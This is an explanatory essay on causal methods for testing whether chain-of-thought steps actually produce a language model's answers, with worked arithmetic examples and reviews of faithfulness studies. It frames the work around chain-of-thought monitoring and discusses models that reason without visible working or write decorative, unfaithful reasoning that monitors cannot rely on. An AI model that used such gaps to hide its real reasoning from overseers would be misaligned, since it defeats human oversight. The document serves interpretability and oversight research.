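# Forcing a reasoning step in a language model: counterfactual interventions on the chain of thought, and what they identify

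## Background: reasoning steps as causes of an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a problem, most current models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Reading the chain cannot show whether its steps cause the answer, even though each step seems to lead to the next and the last one to the answer. To test this, researchers replace one step with other text, keep the question and the earlier steps the same, let the model continue from there, and look at the answer it gives.

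The tools for interpreting such an experiment come from statistics and are older than language models. Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed the idea of a potential outcome, James Robins extended it to treatments that follow one another in time, and Judea Pearl added a notation for interventions and a theory of causal graphs. These tools suit a chain of thought rather well because its steps occur in a fixed order and an experimenter can overwrite any one of them.

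### Why the question matters

People read chains of thought to oversee AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions, chain of thought, or both, to block harmful actions. Reading the chain of thought can help because a system that reasons in human language may write down an intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring for that reason, but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

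All of this is much less useful if the written steps have little effect on what the model does next, and there is a good deal of evidence that a stated reason can accompany an answer without producing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) collects some of it. Models whose answers shift with a biasing feature of the prompt give other reasons for those answers, and reasoning models that rely on a hint mention it less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which models settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. A chain that omits the hint is incomplete, but its steps may still help produce the answer.

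Models also need the working less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved this way take about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. A model that can reach the right answer with no working may still depend on its working when it writes some, but nobody can now assume that it does.

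### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token, p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), and a last factor for stopping, where each factor depends on all the text before it.

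This is why an edit in the middle of a text can change what follows. Tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems give an example in which a model has written that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. Changing "blue" to "green" before the model generates the last word changes that word from "sea" to "trees". The model computes its probabilities from the preceding text, regardless of who wrote it.

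The text before a model's answer includes the question as well as any working the model has written. When a model answers 204 + 443, for example, both numbers are still in the text, so the answer can come from the working, the question, or both.

### The causal graph of prompt, steps and answer

Suppose the model does this sum column by column. It writes "4 + 3 = 7" for the ones, "0 + 4 = 4" for the tens and "2 + 4 = 6" for the hundreds, and then the answer, 647. The step under study is the tens line.

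A causal graph has a node for each of these pieces of text and an arrow wherever one may directly influence another. The prompt has an arrow to the tens line, which takes its digits from the prompt. The tens line has an arrow to the answer, because the answer's middle digit may be copied from the tens line's result. The prompt also has an arrow directly to the answer, because the model can add the two numbers without using its working. The ones line comes before the tens line and the answer, so it has arrows to both. The hundreds line comes between the tens line and the answer and can pass influence from the first to the second.

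The strong claims in a causal graph are about what it leaves out, since drawing an arrow only allows for a direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) defines these graphs so that a missing arrow means no direct effect, and any common cause of two variables must appear on the graph, measured or not. In a language model, every earlier piece of text can in principle affect every later one, so we can confidently leave out only the arrows that run backward. How much each earlier piece affects each later one is an empirical question.

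Two very different models can therefore share this graph and even write the same chain. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) outlines the two extremes. In one, the computation behind a step affects the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model still writes the step, but the text before the step determines nearly everything that follows.

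*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines this contrast precisely, using chains of three expressions, e₁, e₂ and e₃. The model's e₃ depends only on e₂ under perfect step-by-step reasoning, and only on e₁ under perfect skip-step reasoning. As long as e₂ follows correctly from e₁, both kinds of model produce the same e₃, so a correct chain does not distinguish between them. Inserting an e₂ that does not follow from e₁ makes their outputs differ. In the sum, for example, we can overwrite the tens line with "0 + 4 = 5". A model that assembles its answer from the working then writes 657, while a model that adds the numbers in the question still writes 647.

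### Mediators, confounders and forced values

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. If the prompt changes from 204 + 443 to 214 + 443, the tens line changes to "1 + 4 = 5" and the answer to 657. The tens line mediates the prompt's effect to the extent that the answer changed because the tens line did. The rest of the effect takes other routes. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the further definitions needed to divide the effect properly between these routes.

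A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* shows a mediator C in a chain, X → C → Y, and a confounder C in a fork, X ← C → Y. The prompt and the ones line both confound the effect of the tens line on the answer, because each influences the tens line and the answer.

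The same piece of text can be both a mediator and a confounder. The ones line mediates the effect of the prompt on the answer, and it confounds the effect of the tens line on the answer. Correlations alone are not enough to determine which role it has. Pearl (2009) makes this point in *Causal inference in statistics*: the old textbook definition of a confounder, anything associated with both cause and outcome, also fits a mediator. Robins found the same problem in studies of smoking, as Richardson and Rotnitzky explain. Emphysema predicts both how much a person will go on smoking and when they will die, so it seems like something to adjust for, but earlier smoking is one of its causes. With the standard methods of 1982, researchers could find an effect of smoking in such data even if there was none.

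Forcing a step, written do(S = s), means setting it to the value s from outside, whatever the model would have written. *Causality, mediation and time* explains Pearl's image of this as surgery: the intervention removes the arrows that point into the forced variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. For the sum, let x be the prompt, a the ones line, s the tens line, b the hundreds line and y the answer. Left to itself, the model produces a chain and an answer with probability

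P(a, s, b, y | x) = P(a | x) · P(s | x, a) · P(b | x, a, s) · P(y | x, a, s, b).

Forcing the tens line to a value s* deletes the factor that used to generate it and puts s* wherever s appears in the others:

P(a, b, y | x, do(S = s*)) = P(a | x) · P(b | x, a, s*) · P(y | x, a, s*, b).

Robins published this rule for medical treatments in 1986 as the g-computation algorithm formula. After the surgery, the prompt can still affect the answer but not the tens line.

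A potential outcome is the answer the model would give if a reasoning step were forced to a particular value. In Pearl's notation, Yₓ(u) is the value the outcome Y would take in individual u if the treatment were at level x. Here an individual is one run of the model, defined by a prompt and the random numbers the sampler uses. Each run has one potential answer for "0 + 4 = 4" and another for "0 + 4 = 5", but an experimenter who completes the run once sees only one of them.

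A causal quantity is identified when the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine it. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe two extremes from medicine. The average potential outcome is not identified if doctors choose treatments using unrecorded signs of a patient's prospects, because the treated patients are not representative. It is identified if a coin flip chooses the treatment, and a simple comparison of groups then gives the answer. Experiments on chains of thought are closer to the coin flip, because the experimenter chooses the step and can see all the text before it. So, with that text fixed, forcing a step and merely conditioning on it can give the same result.

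### Seeing a step and forcing it

Without that control the two can differ widely. Imagine 1,000 prompts that ask for 204 + 443, of which 100 come from a bad scan with smudged digits. On clean prompts the model gets the tens line and the answer each wrong 1% of the time. On smudged prompts it gets the tens line wrong 50% of the time and the answer wrong 40% of the time. Suppose the model never uses its tens line to produce the answer, so the two errors are independent within each kind of prompt.

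The tens line has no effect on the answer here, though someone reading only the transcripts would think it did. About 20 of the 59 runs with a wrong tens line (34%) end in a wrong answer, compared with about 29 of the 941 runs with a correct tens line (3%). The smudges cause this whole difference. If the tens line is forced to the wrong value in all 1,000 runs, 49 answers are wrong, and the number is the same if it is forced to the correct value.

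Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions adds a further level above these two. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) names the levels seeing, doing and imagining. For the tens line they look like this:

| Level | Question | Notation | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | When the model happens to write 5 in the tens line, how often does it answer 657? | P(Y = 657 \| S = 5) | Transcripts of undisturbed runs |
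| Doing | When an experimenter writes 5 there, how often does it answer 657? | P(Y = 657 \| do(S = 5)) | Runs with an overwritten line |
| Imagining | This run wrote 4 and answered 647. Would it have answered 657 with a 5? | P(Y₅ = 657 \| S = 4, Y = 647) | An account of how the sampler uses its random numbers |

### Average effects and the fate of one run

Most experiments on reasoning steps answer the question in the middle row by estimating an average effect. Suppose an experimenter keeps the prompt and the ones line fixed, forces the tens line to 4, and samples 100 continuations, one of which ends in 657. With the tens line forced to 5, 60 out of 100 continuations end in 657. From this starting point, the average effect of writing 5 instead of 4 is to raise the probability of answering 657 by 0.59.

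It does not show what would have happened in a particular run that wrote 4 and answered 647 if that run had written 5 instead. The 100 continuations with a 5 were each sampled with new random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues note that interventions only produce new, unrelated samples, whereas a counterfactual keeps the original run's sampling noise and changes only the step. They also point out that two mechanisms can give the same result under every possible intervention and still give different counterfactuals.

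Replacing a step can change the outcomes of individual runs even when the average effect is zero. Suppose 50 runs in 100 are correct with the original step, and 50 in 100 with a replacement. These counts would be the same whether the replacement changed nothing or made all 50 runs that would have been correct wrong and all 50 that would have been wrong correct.

Robins came to causal inference through a question of this kind. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount that Robins, as a young doctor, testified in workers' compensation cases where the issue was whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a particular person's death or illness. Robins and Sander Greenland proved in 1989 that epidemiological data can only put bounds on that probability, not determine it, even when there is no confounding.

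## What the answer "under a forced step" means

In the experiment that gave an average effect of 0.59, the experimenter overwrote the tens line and then let the model keep writing. The experimenter could instead have kept the original hundreds line, asked for the answer immediately, or deleted the tens line without replacing it. Researchers report the result of any of these procedures as the effect of the step, but the procedures measure different quantities, and the same model can score 0.9 on one and 0 on another.

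### Four quantities with one name

In this section, sₖ is the step under study, s′ is the text that replaces it, and y is the model's original answer. The prefix h consists of the prompt and the steps before sₖ, and ℓ consists of the steps the model originally wrote after sₖ.

(a) The experimenter forces the step and lets the model rewrite everything after it. The probability of the original answer is then

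P(y | h, do(Sₖ = s′)) = Σ P(ℓ′ | h, s′) · P(y | h, s′, ℓ′),

where the sum runs over every continuation ℓ′ the model might write. The total effect is the difference between this probability under the original step and under the replacement:

TE = P(y | h, do(Sₖ = sₖ)) − P(y | h, do(Sₖ = s′)).

It includes every route from the step to the answer, including the routes through later steps.

(b) The experimenter forces the step but keeps the later steps as they were. The effect is now

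DE = P(y | h, sₖ, ℓ) − P(y | h, s′, ℓ).

Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect because it holds the variables between cause and outcome at stated values. It therefore excludes any effect the step has on the answer by changing the later steps.

(c) The experimenter deletes the step. Either formula still applies, with s′ as the empty text. A deletion only withholds information rather than giving the model false information, as a wrong replacement does. The model may be able to supply what is missing, and if it is allowed to rewrite the rest, it can write the deleted step again.

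(d) The experimenter also changes the context around the step, for instance by putting errors into the earlier steps. The formulas stay the same, but a corrupted prefix h̃ replaces h, and the effect of the step can be much larger or smaller under h̃ than under h.

After forcing a step, some papers count changed answers, while others measure how far the probability or log probability of the original answer falls.

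### The same sum under each experiment

With a closing line added, the earlier column sum for 204 + 443 reads "4 + 3 = 7", "0 + 4 = 4", "2 + 4 = 6", "The sum is 647". A hypothetical model copies its answer from the closing line whenever there is one. When it writes the closing line, or answers without one, it takes each digit from the matching line of working with probability 0.9. The rest of the time, or if that line of working is missing, it adds the column from the question, always correctly. It also always writes the hundreds line correctly.

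| Experiment on the tens line | P(647) with the original line | P(647) after the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Write "0 + 4 = 5" and let the model rewrite the rest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| (b) Write "0 + 4 = 5" and keep the hundreds and closing lines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (c) Delete the line, and keep or rewrite the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (d) As in (a), but with "4 + 3 = 8" in the ones line | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

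All four rows describe the same model. The effect in (b) is zero because the closing line already contains the result and the model copies it. If the chain had no closing line, (b) would also give 0.90, even though the model would be using its tens line as before. Deleting the line has no effect because this model can add. The tens line matters little in (d) because a run with a wrong ones digit usually misses 647 whatever the tens line contains.

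Real chains often have such closing lines. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) collected correct chains for competition mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve without writing out their reasoning. They then removed every step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. The remaining steps still led to the correct answer in 2,430 of 3,578 chains for GPT-OSS-20B, but in only 726 of 2,169 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. An experimenter who alters an earlier step but leaves such lines in place is mostly testing whether the model can copy the answer.

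### Letting the model rewrite the rest

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic ran an early experiment of type (a) alongside a truncation test. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of about four sentences each per question. In the added-mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there and answered. In the truncation test, they cut the chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. Truncation measures the combined effect of all the removed sentences, so it does not isolate any single step.

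For both tests, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the position of the cut or the mistake, and reported the area over the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the areas were 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, they were 0.02 and 0.07. The model's reliance on the chain was only weakly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On the logic questions of LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the areas were the second highest of the eight tasks.

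The added-mistake score was higher than the truncation score on every task. We would expect this from the sum above, since a wrong line can mislead a model that would have managed without it. Resampling may also have raised the score. Lanham and colleagues compared the new answer with the original one, and some answers would have changed just because the model sampled the rest of the chain again. The total effect instead compares the new answer with answers the model gives when it continues from the unaltered sentence.

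Leo Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, ran a similar test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Gao took chains that had led to a correct answer, changed one random number by up to 3, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 33% of the time. GPT-4 also recovered 65% of the time on problems it had failed when it answered without a chain, which suggests that it did not succeed simply because it could do without the working. A model can repair a forced error in the lines it writes afterwards, so the total effect of the error can be small even if the model relies heavily on those later lines.

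The same caution applies to *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), which presents a method for auditing agents (language models that work through a task in several steps). Khanzadeh replaced the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent with one that contradicted it and reran the agent from that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity S between the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 − S. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the answers were nearly the same despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

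These are total effects for the first step only. In one case the agent was forced to start by denying human-caused climate change and still gave almost its original answer. Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the reasoning is "theater", but also observes that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In those runs the later steps may have carried the correction to the answer, but the experiment did not test this. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper gives the size of the study as 500 queries in one place and 30 traces in another, and 30 traces would be too few to produce those three percentages.

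### Three answers from one set of models

LIFT is a training method that aims to make models depend more on their written steps. It is useful here because its evaluation measures three of these quantities on the same models. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replaced each step with an irrelevant fact from a related domain, reworded to match the style of the original. Their main score is the drop in the log probability of the original answer a to question q,

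s = log p(a | q, original chain) − log p(a | q, altered chain),

where the model has rewritten everything after the replaced step. A score of s means that the original answer has become eˢ times less likely. They also computed a "static" version that keeps the later steps, and a truncation version that removes the step and everything after it. These are some of the averages for the baseline models, which they had trained on final answers alone instead of with LIFT:

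| Model and task | Later steps rewritten | Later steps kept | Step and later steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Swaroop and colleagues expect the static score to be lower, because a later step that computes the answer hides a change in an earlier one. This holds in three of the four rows. The order is reversed for Mistral-7B on SVAMP, where the original answer becomes about 2.8 times less likely if the model rewrites the later steps and about 7.8 times less likely if it does not. This is probably because a model that rewrites the later steps can ignore or correct the odd line, while the static version leaves that line in a chain that no longer makes sense.

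Truncation does the most damage in every row, the reverse of what Lanham and colleagues found. This could be because their model could answer most of the 2023 multiple-choice questions without any working, whereas Mistral-7B gets only 8% of GSM8K problems right without it.

The main score averages the log probability of the original answer over the rewritten chains, so it is not quite the total effect, even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the answer's probability was 0.99 before the intervention, and afterwards is 0.01 following nine of ten rewritten chains and 0.99 following the tenth. The average log probability falls by 4.1. But the answer's average probability is now 0.108, and the log of that is only 2.2 lower than at the start. Averaging logs gives extra weight to the chains that leave the answer with the lowest probability.

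LIFT then trains the model on chains in which the replacement lowered the probability of the original answer. All three scores were higher with LIFT than with the baseline for every model and task, though the training used only the first kind of intervention. On GSM8K, the LIFT-trained Mistral-7B had a main score of 1.71, compared with 1.16 for the baseline, and a truncation score of 5.32, compared with 3.95. It solved 41% of the problems, while the baseline solved 50%.

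### Deleting one unit at a time

AttriCoT extends the question from the answer to every later piece of the chain. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt, the chain and the answer into units, usually sentences. They delete one unit, keep all the others, and pass the edited text through the model once to find how probable each later unit still is. Nothing is rewritten, so this is deletion with the later steps kept. They then fit a linear equation for each unit t,

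log-probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ βⱼₜ · 1(unit j is present) + error,

where the sum runs over the earlier units and the log probability is an average per token. The coefficient βⱼₜ is the importance of unit j for unit t.

These equations form a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. The default design takes one measurement with everything present and one for each earlier unit, with that unit missing. That gives as many measurements as coefficients, so the fit adds nothing to the raw data. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, βⱼₜ is the drop in log probability when unit j is missing.

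AttriCoT gives direct effects between pairs of units and does not account for the probability that the model would have written something else in between. In an ordinary linear causal model, multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding up the paths gives a total effect. AttriCoT's coefficients can't be combined this way because the equation for a unit predicts how probable its text is, while the next equation takes only the unit's presence or absence as input.

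To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to a fifth of the earlier ones, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit fell. On GSM8K with one 8-billion-parameter model, the area under the resulting curve was 231 for AttriCoT, 196 for the closest rival method, and 136 for the best result from asking a language model to rank the units. AttriCoT came first in nearly all combinations of the four models and five datasets tested. The test deletes text just as the method does, so it shows that the scores predict the effects of further deletions, but not whether they would predict the effect of a false step.

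The scores also give a hint about the direct path from prompt to answer. The prompt's share of importance is high for the first units, declines, and then rises again in the middle to late part of the chain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question at that point to check an answer they have reached.

### Reading the answer right after the step

The True-Thinking Score averages the effect of a step over two versions of its context. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a step to get s′, and do the same to all the earlier steps to get the corrupted prefix h̃. They add the words "The final result is" directly after the step and record the model's confidence in y, the answer it gives after the full chain. The score is

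TTS = ½ · ( |P(y | h, sₖ) − P(y | h, s′)| + |P(y | h̃, sₖ) − P(y | h̃, s′)| ).

The first term is the effect with the earlier steps intact, and the second is the effect with all of them corrupted. For the tens line of the sum these are 0.90 and 0.09, so the score is about 0.50.

Most steps score far lower than that. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

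Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" claims more than the test can show. The model has to answer right after the step, so the test misses any effect the step would have through later steps. A line that introduces a variable or picks a method may be essential to the solution but score close to zero, because the model can't answer at that point with or without it. Later steps score higher on average, as we would expect if this happens often, but the reason could also be that later steps matter more.

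A pruning experiment gives some independent support. Zhao and colleagues ranked the reasoning steps of Nemotron3-Super-120B by score and gave the model chains with some of the steps removed. Accuracy fell little when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but dropped quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. So the model can mostly do without the low-scoring half once the rest is written, though it may have needed some of those steps to write the others.

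### When two steps each suffice

Suppose a model works out a sum by columns and gets 647, then checks it another way and gets 647 again. Suppose also that it answers 647 as long as at least one of the two results is present. Overwriting either result alone leaves the answer unchanged, so each step seems to have no effect, but overwriting both changes the answer. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are present and either would have been enough.

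The True-Thinking Score uses a corrupted context to catch such cases. In a post about the work on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which produce the answer only together with other steps, from "or" steps, which would produce it alone. A check that confirms an earlier result is an "or" step. A test that leaves the earlier result intact will label the check unfaithful, even if the model would have relied on the check without that result.

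Gao's Shapley values deal with the problem more generally. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(C) be the probability of the answer when only the steps in the set C are intact. The Shapley value of step k is

φₖ = Σ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · [v(C ∪ {k}) − v(C)],

where n is the number of steps and the sum runs over all sets C of the other steps. It is the average difference the step makes if one restores the steps one at a time in random order.

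With only two steps, this is the average of the effect with the other step intact and the effect with it corrupted, which is the idea behind the True-Thinking Score. With three steps the two can part ways. Gao gives the example of a model that looks at three places in the text and goes with the most common value. Say that it needs two lines to agree before it accepts a result. For the last step in each case, the effects are:

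| How the model uses the steps | Effect with the others intact | Effect with the others corrupted | Average of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both of two steps | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Needs either of two steps | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Needs any two of three steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Uses none of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the last step makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two is intact, a combination the True-Thinking Score does not test. If both others are intact, they are enough without the last step, and if both are corrupted, the last step is not enough.

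The number of combinations doubles with every added step, so Gao computed Shapley values only for the numbers in a chain, replacing them with underscores and measuring their influence on each later number. Each number stays in its place in the text, and only the order of restoring them varies. A commenter's objection that Shapley values assume steps can join in any order, while order matters in a text, is therefore slightly off. But many of the combinations are texts full of blanks, unlike anything the model would write, and the average includes the model's behavior on them.

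Zhao and colleagues call their two terms necessity and sufficiency. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses these words in a stricter sense and applies them to whole chains. It defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a run that failed with another chain would have succeeded with the chain being evaluated. Differences in average confidence do not determine this probability, because it concerns individual runs.

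It is hard to tell from single deletions how common overdetermination is in practice. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, which covers 16 models, reports what looks like a clear case, but one of the scores behind it is suspicious. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of GSM8K problems with a chain and 2% without, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time. The 2% is suspicious because the same model scored 3% without a chain on a sentiment task with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. Scores stayed at 0% when the researchers tried other prompt formats, but a lack of reasoning cannot explain results so far below chance.

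The paper also argues, incorrectly, that redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. It reasons that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so at most a fraction 1/k of deletions should change the answer. By this reasoning, the 0.1% observed for GPT-5.4 on sentiment would require 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough to bring the fraction down to zero, because when a deletion disrupts one, the other still leads to the answer.

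Removing many steps together is more informative. Nikankin and colleagues first took out the steps that gave the answer away, then cut each chain at the point where it was first enough for the model to answer correctly. They then deleted further steps one after another, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably probable. Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, the remaining core averaged 18% to 31% of the steps. When they tried the deletions in random order, the cores were only a little larger in most cases, at 22% to 33%. A chain may therefore contain several different cores, and a step missing from one could belong to another.

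## What the confounder is, and when holding the text fixed is enough

An experimenter overwrites a step, the model answers differently, and the experimenter concludes that the step affects the answer. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Nothing else differs between the arms of the experiment, meaning the runs with the original step and the runs with the replacement.
2. The forced value is well defined. If "a wrong tens line" could be any of several texts that lead to different answers, then forcing "a wrong tens line" has no single effect.
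3. The model could have written the replacement itself. If not, the experiment may only show how the model handles strange text.
4. Forcing the step leaves the rest of the mechanism as it was. This fails if, for example, the model treats a planted error as a clue about what sort of document it is continuing.

The first premise is false when there is a confounder. In medicine, this premise is often the hardest to defend, because nobody can list everything that might differ between two groups of patients. For a language model, we can prove the premise if we hold the right text fixed.

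### Why forcing and conditioning agree

Let h be the whole prefix, s the step, ℓ the later steps and y the answer. A model left to itself writes the rest of the text with probability

P(s, ℓ, y | h) = P(s | h) · P(ℓ | h, s) · P(y | h, s, ℓ).

Suppose we run the model many times from h and keep only the runs in which it happens to write s. To get the probability of y among these runs, we sum the expression over all possible later steps ℓ and divide by P(s | h). The first factor cancels:

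P(y | h, s) = Σ P(ℓ | h, s) · P(y | h, s, ℓ).

As before, forcing the step deletes the factor P(s | h), and summing what remains over ℓ gives the same expression. Therefore

P(y | h, do(S = s)) = P(y | h, s).

With the prefix fixed, it makes no difference whether the model or the experimenter wrote the step. If the model writes "0 + 4 = 5" in 3 runs out of 1,000, and answers 657 in 60% of those, it will also answer 657 in 60% of the runs where someone pastes the line in. Pasting takes far fewer runs, since collecting 100 natural examples of this mistake would take about 33,000.

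The equation holds even for a line that the model would write once in a billion runs, so it doesn't show whether a replacement is a reasonable stand-in for the model's own text. That question is the subject of the third premise.

How a step came to be written leaves no information in the network beyond what is in the text. As a network processes text, it computes and stores internal values for every token at every layer, and it uses them when producing later tokens. These values depend only on the tokens and the network's fixed weights, so if we delete them and feed the same text in again, we get the same values back, apart from rounding. The sampler's random draw decides which token comes next and leaves no other trace. This differs from a medical chart, since a doctor may remember things about a patient that nobody wrote down.

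Holding the text fixed means keeping the entire prefix the same, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying a chain of thought into a new user message changes the prefix, even if every word of the reasoning is the same.

### Cases where the text is not enough

Researchers can change a model's internal states directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) prompts a model for only the answer, then replaces one of its internal states with a state recorded while the same model was reasoning step by step about the same question. The prompt is unchanged and the model always picks the most probable token, so any change in the answer comes from the transplanted state. Under this intervention, holding the text fixed no longer holds the internal values fixed, so two runs with identical text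 can end differently.

Some models carry out their reasoning in internal vectors. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token, and it can work out intermediate results without writing any of them. Those vectors still depend only on the text, so this adds no confounder, but there is no written step to overwrite. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies questions in which ten facts lead from one entity to the next. The experimenters changed the vector v that held the entity reached so far:

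v′ = v + Π(v_donor − v),

where v_donor comes from a run with a different starting entity, and Π keeps only the directions that carry the entity's identity. This redirected the final answer. As a control, they used donors that had reached the same entity by a different route, and at least 99.57% of the answers stayed the same. The change in the answer therefore came from the entity, with very little from the rest of the donor's history.

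A third difficulty arises when a company shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning. The hidden raw reasoning can influence both a line of the summary and the answer, so holding only the visible text fixed leaves a confounder free to vary. Some formulas can correct for an unrecorded confounder, but they need further assumptions.

Selecting runs by what happens after the step also biases the comparison. Suppose a model always answers correctly without intervention. An experimenter plants an error in 100 runs, and in 60 of them the model corrects the error and still answers correctly. In the other 40 it answers incorrectly, so the error has lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the experimenter discards the 60 runs because the model corrected the error, the apparent effect is 100 points.

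### Easy and hard questions

The equation above applies to one prefix at a time, so the most common exception is averaging over different prefixes. The equation failed for the pool of clean and smudged prompts, where the step had no effect, and it also fails for pools where the step has some effect.

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. On easy questions it gets a certain step right 90% of the time, and it answers correctly 95% of the time after a right step and 85% after a wrong one. On hard questions it gets the step right 20% of the time, and it answers correctly 40% of the time after a right step and 30% after a wrong one.

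| | Right steps | Correct answers after them | Wrong steps | Correct answers after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Hard questions | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All questions | 1,100 | 935 (85%) | 900 | 325 (36%) |

In the 2,000 transcripts, accuracy is 85% after a right step and 36% after a wrong one, a gap of 49 points. But a right step raises accuracy by only 10 points, whether the question is easy or hard. The rest of the gap arises because 82% of the right steps are on easy questions, compared with 11% of the wrong ones.

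Writing d for difficulty, what the reader of transcripts sees is

P(y | s) = Σ P(d | s) · P(y | d, s),

while forcing the step gives

P(y | do(S = s)) = Σ P(d) · P(y | d, s).

The two differ only in how much weight they give to easy and hard questions. When the experimenter forces the step, half of the runs in each arm are on easy questions, so accuracy is 67.5% with the right step and 57.5% with the wrong one.

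The second formula also lets us calculate the effect from transcripts alone, if we can sort the questions by difficulty. We can do that here because the example has exactly two levels of difficulty, but real questions vary in more ways than anyone can sort them by. Running both arms from the same prefix avoids the problem because the difficulty is then the same in both, even if no one has measured it.

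Fixing the question alone is not enough either, because the earlier steps are confounders too, like the ones line in the column sum.

### Question difficulty in real data

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) bears on how much correlation difficulty can produce by itself. It examines the claim that a run's success can be predicted from the model's internal values within a few tokens. The evidence for this claim comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those values. Their usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

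Each such pair of runs comes either from the same problem or from two different ones, so the score splits into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A predictor that knows only which problem it is looking at scores exactly 0.5 within problems, but it can do very well between them. In the example above, a score that records only "easy" or "hard" would reach 0.83. If a study has one run per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high score is no evidence that the probe has picked up anything about the run itself.

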